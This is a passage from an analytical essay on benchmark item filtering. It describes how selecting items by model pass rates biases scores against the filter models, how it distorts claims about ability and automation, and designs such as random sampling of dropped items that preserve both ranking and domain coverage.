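No term on the right can be negative. In the example, the right side is (6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.7) / 40 = 0.15, or 15 points.

This proof holds only if the same runs are used for the vote and for A's score. If A attempts the items again, it will probably pass some that it failed before, and the algebra no longer determines the direction of the change. A would usually still lose something, because models tend to fail again where they failed before.

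The proof also applies only to rules that keep the items few models pass. Suppose the rule instead drops an item when all four models on the panel pass it or all four fail it. If B, C and D all fail an item, it stays only if A passes, which helps A. If they all pass, it stays only if A fails, which hurts A. The net effect depends on which case is more common, so in a pool of very hard items, counting a model's own result in the filter could help that model.

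### The size of the penalty

Li measured the penalty with archived results from BigCodeBench and MMLU. For each panel size, he drew 100 random panels and applied the published filtering rules. He then replaced one member with an outside model, recorded the change in that member's score, and subtracted the change caused by replacing a different member instead.

On BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points from being included in a panel of 8 and 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points in a panel of 8 and 1.03 in a panel of 64. The penalty shrank almost in proportion to the growth of the panel on BigCodeBench but more slowly on MMLU, where it fell by a factor of about six when the panel grew eightfold.

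Many of the gaps people use to rank models are smaller than a 4-point penalty. If an outside model leads a member of an eight-model panel by 3 points, and the member is scored on the same runs that were used in the vote, the vote could account for the whole lead. Comparing two members of the same panel is fairer because both carry a penalty, though the penalties may not be equal.

BigCodeBench gives each task in two prompt formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter instruction in plain language. Li used the panel's answers to the first format for the vote and scored its members on the second. With eight members, the penalty was 1.24 points on the second format, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. Across panel sizes, and with the formats swapped, the penalty on the format not used in the vote was 31 to 34 percent as large as the penalty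 on the one that was. About two-thirds of the penalty was therefore specific to the answers used in the vote, and the rest remained when the models answered a different prompt.

The effect also extended to related models that had never voted. For each of seven model lines, such as Qwen and Mistral, Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from that line with panels in which three of those four were replaced by models from other lines with similar pass rates. On the items the first panels kept, the line's non-voting models lost 0.66 points relative to similar models from unaffected lines (95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.80). That is too small to matter in most comparisons, but it could decide a near tie.

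### What happened on released benchmarks

Random panels show how filtering could change model rankings, but benchmark builders choose their panels and often combine the votes with other criteria. Li therefore also checked whether models ranked differently on four released subsets than on the larger sets those subsets came from.

BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. One of its criteria is that fewer than half of a panel of models solved the task. For comparison, SWE-bench Lite selects tasks by rules about their scope and SWE-bench Verified selects them by human review, both without using model results.

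*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions. Four of the eight models were versions of Llama 2, which gave that family unusual influence over the filter. The filter couldn't remove a question that all four missed, because removal required five correct answers and there were only four other models.

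In the table below, a pair of models changes order if one leads on the full set and the other leads on the subset. A change in order is established only if both leads are too large to be explained by which items happened to be in the sets.

| Subset | Pairs of models | Pairs that change order | Expected from random subsets of the same size | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 4 | 1–9 | 0 |
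| SWE-bench Verified | 276 | 2 | 0–6 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, without models derived from the panel | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| The same questions, only models scoring at least 30% on them | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | 0 |
| The same questions, with models derived from the panel | 11,781 | 909 | Not computed | 36 |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, 8 percent of the model pairs changed order, but a random set of the same size, 148 tasks, would often reorder as many. None of these reversals was shown to be more than chance, but this is weak evidence that they all were chance, because 148 tasks are too few to show which model is better in most close comparisons.

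On the MMLU questions, by contrast, filtering changed the order of far more pairs of models than random subsets would, mainly among weak models. Of the models not derived from the panel, 31 scored below 40 percent on the full set. These models scored between 24 and 27 percent on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Among models that scored at least 30 percent on the kept questions, the number of changes was typical of random subsets.

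The other changes involved models related to those on the panel. In all 36 established reversals, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Harder questions alone don't seem to explain this. Of the 770 pairs comparing a model derived from Llama-2-7b with an unrelated model, 315 changed order on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, compared with 34 to 44 on random subsets that Li matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer.

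The filter models lost an average of 1.68 points on the kept questions, relative to models of similar overall accuracy. Results were available for only five of the eight filter models, and they varied widely. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained about one point.

The archives hold only one run per model and prompt format, so they can't show how the penalty changes when builders run each model several times. Li inferred each model's line from its name. The panel experiments cover only two benchmarks. On MMLU, he couldn't separate the questions the panel removed from those the experts removed later, so the votes may not account for all the losses among Llama 2 descendants. Many of the models tested on MMLU also scored close to chance, which is rarely true of the models people compare today.

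### Benchmarks that warn about their own filter

Some benchmark builders now disclose that their filtering may put certain models at a disadvantage. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents expert-written science questions from OpenAI. The team tested draft questions on the company's internal models. Question writers had to change an olympiad-style question if a model answered it correctly, and they discarded or heavily revised a research question if a model scored well on it. The paper states that the benchmark is probably biased against those models.

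GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad questions, with 77 percent to Gemini 3 Pro's 76. If the filter worked against OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2's real lead may be larger. A lead of the same size for Gemini would have been much harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't estimate the bias. The public set has 100 olympiad questions, so a one-point lead is a difference of one question.

For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues cite the same risk and used four filter models from two developers to reduce it.

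*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, checks whether filtering favoured the models used as filters. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was also evaluated and scored 9.06, while the related Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't a filter model, scored 9.36. The paper takes this as evidence against an advantage, but the evidence is weak because Opus may simply be the safer model. The paper also includes a better test, which subtracts each model's average score and each question's average score before looking for a remaining difference.

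A subset of hard items needs the same disclosure because it can reorder models even when the full set is sound. On the full SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues report 94.9 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. On the 51 tasks of the hard subset, Gemini scores 58.8 percent and Sonnet 88.2 percent. If both scores come from the same runs, Gemini failed 21 of the hard tasks and about 12 of the other 591, while Sonnet failed 6 of the hard tasks and about 38 of the others, a weakness that the hard score alone doesn't show. Choosing the hard tasks from the failures of Gemini or similar models could produce this pattern, and so could a real difference in which tasks are hard for each model. The two models also ran in different agent software.

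### Which remedies help

**Larger and more varied panels.** A larger panel reduces the penalty for a model's own vote, but it is expensive for agent tasks. At $3.70 an attempt, running each model once on 200 items costs about $5,900 for 8 models and $71,000 for 96. A larger panel also doesn't reduce the effect of having related models on it. On MMLU, that effect stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points in Li's experiments, because larger random panels contained more models from the same line.

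Varying the models on the panel takes fewer resources. *LIME* (2024), a benchmark for models that process images and text, used ten different types of open models. It dropped questions that six or more answered correctly and sent those that none answered correctly to a model and then to people for review. In Li's experiment, spreading the places on the panel across model lines reduced the loss for the line that had previously filled half of them. The lines that gained a place lost at most about a quarter of a point. Li didn't test whether the resulting rankings were more accurate, and Phang and colleagues point out that a varied panel won't stop a filter from favouring items with disputed labels.

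Rerunning the filter models on the finished benchmark corrects for regression to the mean, but it can't restore the items that a filter model reliably solves, as the example of F and G shows. One-third of the penalty remained when BigCodeBench's prompts changed. More may remain after fresh runs on the same prompts, because a model's results are probably more alike on the same prompt than on two different ones.

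A benchmark builder can filter items with models that nobody will compare on the benchmark, such as older ones. MMLU-Pro's filter models were all small, and the table above shows no unusual reordering among models that were unrelated to them and scored clearly above guessing. But weak filter models leave in many items that are easy for strong models, and a new model may be related to an old filter model.

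Another option is to choose the items using some developers' models and compare only the other developers' models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) split the models on five benchmarks into halves by owner. They used one half to find the items that least favoured any model family, scored the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves, so no model was scored on items chosen using its own owner's models.

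Zheng and Yang's selection of items barely changed overall rankings, but it often reversed the order of models with close scores. On four of the five benchmarks, it reversed 31 to 47 percent of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other, while random subsets of the same length and similar content reversed only 11 to 25 percent. On the fifth, it reversed no more pairs than random subsets did. Zheng and Yang weren't filtering for difficulty, but their result suggests that a lead of less than one point between families often depends on which items the builder kept. Splitting models by owner doesn't completely separate related ones, since one company may build its model on another's.

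Li advises builders to name the models on the panel and the model line each belongs to, state the rule and how it treats ties, and keep every model's result on every item. The treatment of ties matters because, when four of eight models pass an item, the BigCodeBench-Hard rule drops it and the MMLU-Pro rule keeps it. Li also recommends reporting panel members and related models separately from other models, and stating whether their scores come from the runs used for filtering.

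Results on the dropped items are especially useful because results on the kept items alone show which items would be dropped if one model were excluded from the selection, but not which would be restored. If builders release both, anyone can repeat the selection without a particular model and see whether that model's rank changes. *APIFlow-Bench* already reports its scores with and without the tasks it flagged, and builders could likewise report scores with and without each filter model's results in the selection. Builders who can't publish the dropped items because they hope to repair and reuse them can still publish the pass and fail results under anonymous item numbers.

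## What claims a filtered benchmark can support

A benchmark score measures how a model did on one set of items. People usually want to conclude something broader from it, for example that the model can or can't do most accounting work. Validity is how far the evidence supports that conclusion. A benchmark can have sound items and careful graders and still be poor evidence for the conclusion people draw from it.

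### From a low score to a missing ability

Suppose a model scores 24 percent on a filtered set of coding tasks. The conclusion that it can't do most coding work depends on four premises.

| Premise | What repeated runs show | What review adds | What neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model failed these items | An upper bound on its pass rate in one setup | Whether crashes or time limits caused the failures | Its pass rate with other tools, budgets or prompts |
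| The items are feasible and fairly graded | After a genuine pass, that the grader accepts at least one solution | Independent solutions, and gaps between the instruction and the tests | Proof of feasibility for items that nobody has solved |
| The model failed at the intended skill | Where in each run it went wrong | Whether that step needs the skill the author had in mind | How it would do with the other obstacles removed |
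| The items represent the domain | Almost nothing | Whether each item is realistic | How common each kind of item is in the domain |

If a reader is 90 percent sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the reader should be only about 66 percent sure that all four hold.

An item can be sound and still test the wrong thing. The Terminal-Bench 3 auditors, for example, looked for cases where an agent runs out of time installing software, so its failure doesn't show whether it could solve the central problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 21 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed require a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. It recommends testing such side skills separately, letting the model retry after a formatting error, and checking whether the model's typical errors involve the ability that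 the benchmark is meant to measure.

The premise that the items represent the domain is the hardest to support. Running each item another hundred times wouldn't show how common that kind of item is in real work, and neither would having a reviewer check items one at a time. To support the premise, the builder has to define the domain and know how the items were drawn from it.

### From a high score to a real ability

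A high score on a filtered benchmark supports the claim that a model is skilled in a domain only if the model passed reliably, the graders reject wrong work, the model used the intended skill, and the items represent the domain.

Repeated passes and checks of the grader support the first two premises, but neither can rule out that the answer came from the model's training data. The builder needs new items written after the model's training to rule that out.

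A filtered set also doesn't test whether a model that does well on hard items can do the easy ones, though readers may assume it can. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, pointed out that systems at the top of language leaderboards could fail badly on simple cases of the skills those leaderboards tested. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a builder who has deleted the easy items can't tell whether the problem remains.

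The narrower claim that a model can do a particular task at least some of the time needs much less evidence. A single pass is enough if an expert confirms that it is genuine, however the builder chose the item. Concluding that the model can't do the task requires ruling out every other explanation for its failures.

### What filtering removes from a domain

Bowman and Dahl argued that adversarial filtering, which collects items a model fails, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove the items that test skills the task requires but the filter model already has. The remaining items are less diverse and cluster around that model's weaknesses. The argument depends only on how items are selected, so it applies equally to agent tasks.

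Suppose a company has 1,000 software tickets, 700 of them routine. The filter model solves 675 of the routine tickets and 75 of the others in every run, so the builder drops all 750. Among the remaining tickets, the model solves 60 percent of the routine ones and 20 percent of the others.

| Type of ticket | All tickets | Solved | Tickets kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 690 (99%) | 25 | 15 (60%) |
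| Other | 300 | 120 (40%) | 225 | 45 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 250 | 60 (24%) |

Filtering reduces routine work from 70 percent of the pool to 10 percent of the benchmark, and the model's score falls from 81 to 24 percent. The 24 percent correctly measures how often the model solves tickets that it doesn't always solve. But even if every item on the benchmark is feasible, fairly graded and realistic, the score is a very poor estimate of how much of the company's work the model can do.

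Builders can also lose coverage for practical reasons. Before they selected the hardest tasks for APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the model should refuse the work or ask for missing information, because there were few of them and running them would have required a person to respond. But accountants have to notice when a client's records are incomplete, and the finished benchmark doesn't test whether a model would. Filters that remove leaked items have a similar effect. *When Benchmarks Leak* warns that the remaining items may not represent the original benchmark, especially if the leak detector wrongly flags many clean ones.

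Even heavy exclusion doesn't always change which model comes first. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for search, recommendation and predicting links in databases, whose builders had selected items by fixed rules. Seven of them left out between 20 and 99.97 percent of the units they evaluate, and the documentation of five didn't fully describe the restrictions. For WN18RR, where models predict missing links between word meanings, Li could restore the excluded meanings, which made up 63 percent of the total, as possible answers. Doing so changed every model's score, but only one of 15 pairs of models clearly changed order. That reversal appeared on one of the two main measures and disappeared after Li adjusted for how rare the excluded meanings were.

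Easy tests can also disappear because developers stop reporting them. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models have their strongest results. Saturation is one likely reason, though cost and marketing may matter too. A buyer who wants a model for fairly simple work then has no common test to compare an Indian model with a frontier one.

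### Ranking people and testing what they can do

Educational testers faced the same choice in the 1960s. The psychologist Robert Glaser had tested bomber crews during the Second World War by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. He later worked with teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score. The teaching had succeeded, but ranking those students made no sense, as the testing specialist W. James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014).

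Glaser proposed comparing each score with a defined skill or body of knowledge instead. Testers call this a criterion-referenced interpretation, while a norm-referenced one compares a person with other people. Popham and T. R. Husek developed the distinction in 1969. Their central point, as Dziuban and Vickery summarise it in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1973), is that variation between people's scores is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test. An item that everyone passes doesn't help rank people, but it may belong in a test of what they can do because it covers something they are supposed to know.

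In Popham's example, a class spends the year on 250 difficult words. A student who can spell 225 of them should score about 90 percent on a representative sample. If the teacher first drops 150 words that everyone in the class can spell, the same student can spell 75 of the remaining 100. The new test may rank the students just as well, but a score of 75 percent understates how many of the year's words the student has learned.

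Dziuban and Vickery also describe a 1966 study in which Richard Cox and Julie Vargas compared two ways of selecting items. The first was suited to ranking tests, and the second was based on how much students improved on an item after teaching. The two methods agreed only weakly, and the first would have discarded some items that worked well for measuring learning. In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Hambleton and Novick warned that a test built for ranking will probably omit many objectives or cover them with only a few items. They added that a test built to measure mastery is worse at ranking people because scores on it tend to be close together.

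Woodson disputed the view that variation is irrelevant, arguing in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests* that an item may show no variation in one group of people but must vary in the population it was designed for. A benchmark's population includes any smaller models that people use it to compare. If every model anyone would consider is certain to pass an item, the builder can stop running the item but should still count it as part of the domain.

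Popham later stressed that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe the interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. Scores on the 250 hard tickets may therefore be good evidence that one model is better than another at difficult tickets, but poor evidence that either model can do only a quarter of the work.

### How benchmark builders choose items now

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Only 17 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 7 percent used that method alone. About 46 percent selected at least some items by a rule, a category that would include filtering by pass rate. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

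About 53 percent of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Even so, the gap is large enough that readers shouldn't assume a benchmark represents its domain unless the builder explains why.

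Items can be unrepresentative even if nobody selected them for difficulty. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

### The case for publishing only hard items

There are good reasons to publish a benchmark of only tasks that frontier models fail. A saturated test can't rank the best models, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl also accept that hard tests need fewer examples to detect progress. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 percent, but that detecting one from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many.

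Expert time is also scarce. If experts can review 250 tickets, a random sample of the pool would include only about 62 that the filter model doesn't always solve. The experts would spend three-quarters of their time on tickets that reveal no weakness in that model. Filtering lets them spend all of it on tickets that might show how the next model has improved.

A test doesn't have to represent a whole field to be useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they have driven progress despite their faults. A clear target for researchers can be a set of items that frontier models have failed, and it isn't misleading if the builder describes it that way, as Cole and colleagues do for OWE-Bench. For example, "This model solves 24 percent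 of the tickets that model F failed at least once in eight runs" is an accurate and useful statement.

This defence is convincing for research on the strongest models, but it goes too far if it assumes that a saturated test contains no information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether the way models solve easy items can predict how well they will do on hard ones. It defined an item as saturated if the three best models from the previous six months all solved it. A judge model then compared new models' successful attempts at those items with older models' successes. For 16 new models, predictions based on these comparisons had about one-fifth the mean squared error of predictions that assumed each new model was as capable as the average older one.

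The method isn't yet reliable enough to replace hard items. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 rated the first reasoning models of early 2025 too low. It works best when the judge has access to a model's reasoning, which developers often hide. It also requires older models whose ability on hard items is known, so someone still has to build those items.

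### Which uses suffer most

Ranking suffers least, provided that the builder discloses the filter models and readers want to know which model is better at hard tasks. If they care about the whole domain, the dropped items can still change the answer. Li gives a formula for this. If W is the share of items that the builder dropped, then

lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on dropped items.

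Suppose a new model scores 30 percent on the hard tickets, 6 points ahead of the filter model. The builder dropped three-quarters of the pool, so that lead adds only 1.5 points to the overall comparison. The filter model solved every dropped ticket, so the new model can at best tie on those. If the new model solves 97 percent of them, it solves about 80 percent of all tickets, compared with 81 percent for the filter model. It would then be slightly worse for the company despite its higher benchmark score.

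A filtered set can show that models are improving, but it exaggerates how quickly. If a later model solves 80 percent of the hard tickets and still solves all the dropped ones, the benchmark score rises by 56 points, while the success rate on all the tickets rises by 14, from 81 to 95 percent. Both numbers are correct, and the 56 points may interest a researcher more, but treating them as the gain in everyday usefulness overstates that gain by a factor of four.

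Forecasts of work automation are affected more because they depend on the share of work a model can do. Someone who reads the 24 percent as a share of the job will badly underestimate the model. Even the correct figure, 81 percent, is a share of tickets, not hours. If a routine ticket takes a person 15 minutes and any other ticket takes three hours, the tickets the model solves account for only about half of the working time. A forecaster therefore needs to know how common each kind of task is, how long it takes, and how often the model succeeds at it.

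Mistakes could be most serious when developers use evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold and needs stronger safeguards. If a builder has removed the tasks that current models always solve, a low score on the rest may look reassuring, even though a model that can do the removed tasks might already give an attacker most of the help they need. Flawed items also lower the score, which makes a model look safer than it is. If the builder drops every item that all current models fail, the evaluation loses the items most likely to reveal a dangerous new ability.

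Hambleton and Novick's treatment of pass marks helps explain how much certainty a safety decision requires. In their example, wrongly deciding that a student has mastered a skill is eight times as bad as wrongly deciding that the student hasn't. If there is an 85 percent chance of mastery, passing the student has an expected loss of 8 × 0.15, or 1.2, while holding the student back has an expected loss of 1 × 0.85, or 0.85. The student should therefore repeat the lesson, even though they have probably mastered the skill.

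The same calculation works for a model that may be dangerous. If wrongly treating it as safe is eight times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should be at least 89 percent sure that the model is below the threshold before omitting them. A low score provides much less certainty than that if concluding that the model is safe depends on four premises, each 90 percent certain.

### Designs that keep both uses

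The most useful addition to a hard set is a random sample of the items that the builder would otherwise drop. The builder of the ticket benchmark could keep all 250 hard tickets and 100 of the 750 easy ones, chosen at random. The hard tickets would still be available for comparing the best models. For the whole pool, each sampled easy ticket would count 7.5 times, because it stands for 7.5 tickets. If the new model solves 97 of the 100, its estimated overall success rate is

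0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 97% ≈ 80%.

The margin of error from sampling the easy tickets is only about 3 points. The builder has to review 350 tickets in total, far fewer than 1,000.

This kind of reweighting works because every ticket had some chance of being included. Reweighting can't repair a set after the builder has removed every item of a certain kind. Suppose the builder has only the 250 hard tickets and gives the 25 routine ones 70 percent of the weight, to match their share of the pool. The filter model's score rises to

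0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

That is still 33 points too low, because the routine tickets left after filtering are the harder ones. As Li explains, when a rule always excludes certain items, no weighting of the remaining items can show how models would do on the excluded ones.

A builder can also measure how much filtering changed the mix of tasks. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark made from real sessions between developers and the AI agent OpenClaw, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two mixes are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. After filtering and review, its mix of task types differed from the original by 0.03 bits, and three other features, such as the number of tool calls, differed by less than 0.05 bits. For the ticket benchmark, the drop from 70 to 10 percent routine work is a divergence of about 0.30 bits.

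A low divergence shows only that the filtered benchmark resembles the original sessions in the features the builder measured. If the ticket builder found enough awkward routine tickets to bring the share of routine tickets back to 70 percent, the divergence for ticket type would be zero, but the filter model would still score 48 percent. The original sessions may not represent the domain either. Bowman and Dahl note that questions taken from a real product reflect what its users think it can do. Similarly, developers may never give an agent the tasks they expect it to fail.

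Reporting scores before and after filtering takes little extra work, because the builder already has the runs. *STaD* (2026), which looks for gaps in the skills that models must combine, reports both for a small model, Granite 3.3 8B. On Math-Hard, the model answered 36.6 percent of the original 1,324 questions correctly and 46.4 percent of the 773 that remained after filtering. The paper suggests that the removed questions were mostly ambiguous or noisy. Its figures imply that the model solved only 23 percent of the 551 removed questions, which could be because they were ambiguous or because they were hard.

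Researchers can also check whether a benchmark's results predict results elsewhere. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tests validity by comparing models' estimated ranks on one benchmark with their ranks on another that targets the same ability. A close match is good evidence for a ranking, but the scores could still be too high or too low. For example, two benchmarks made only of hard tickets could rank the models identically while both gave the filter model 24 percent.

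Hard sets also need replacing as models improve. Bowman and Dahl suggested frequent testing on a conventional benchmark, with occasional organised adversarial rounds. A builder could follow this plan by drawing the random sample the same way each year and releasing a new, dated hard set whenever the old one saturates. Scores on different hard sets aren't directly comparable, but running several models on both the old and new sets shows how much the change of items affects scores. These models should not be among those used to filter either set.
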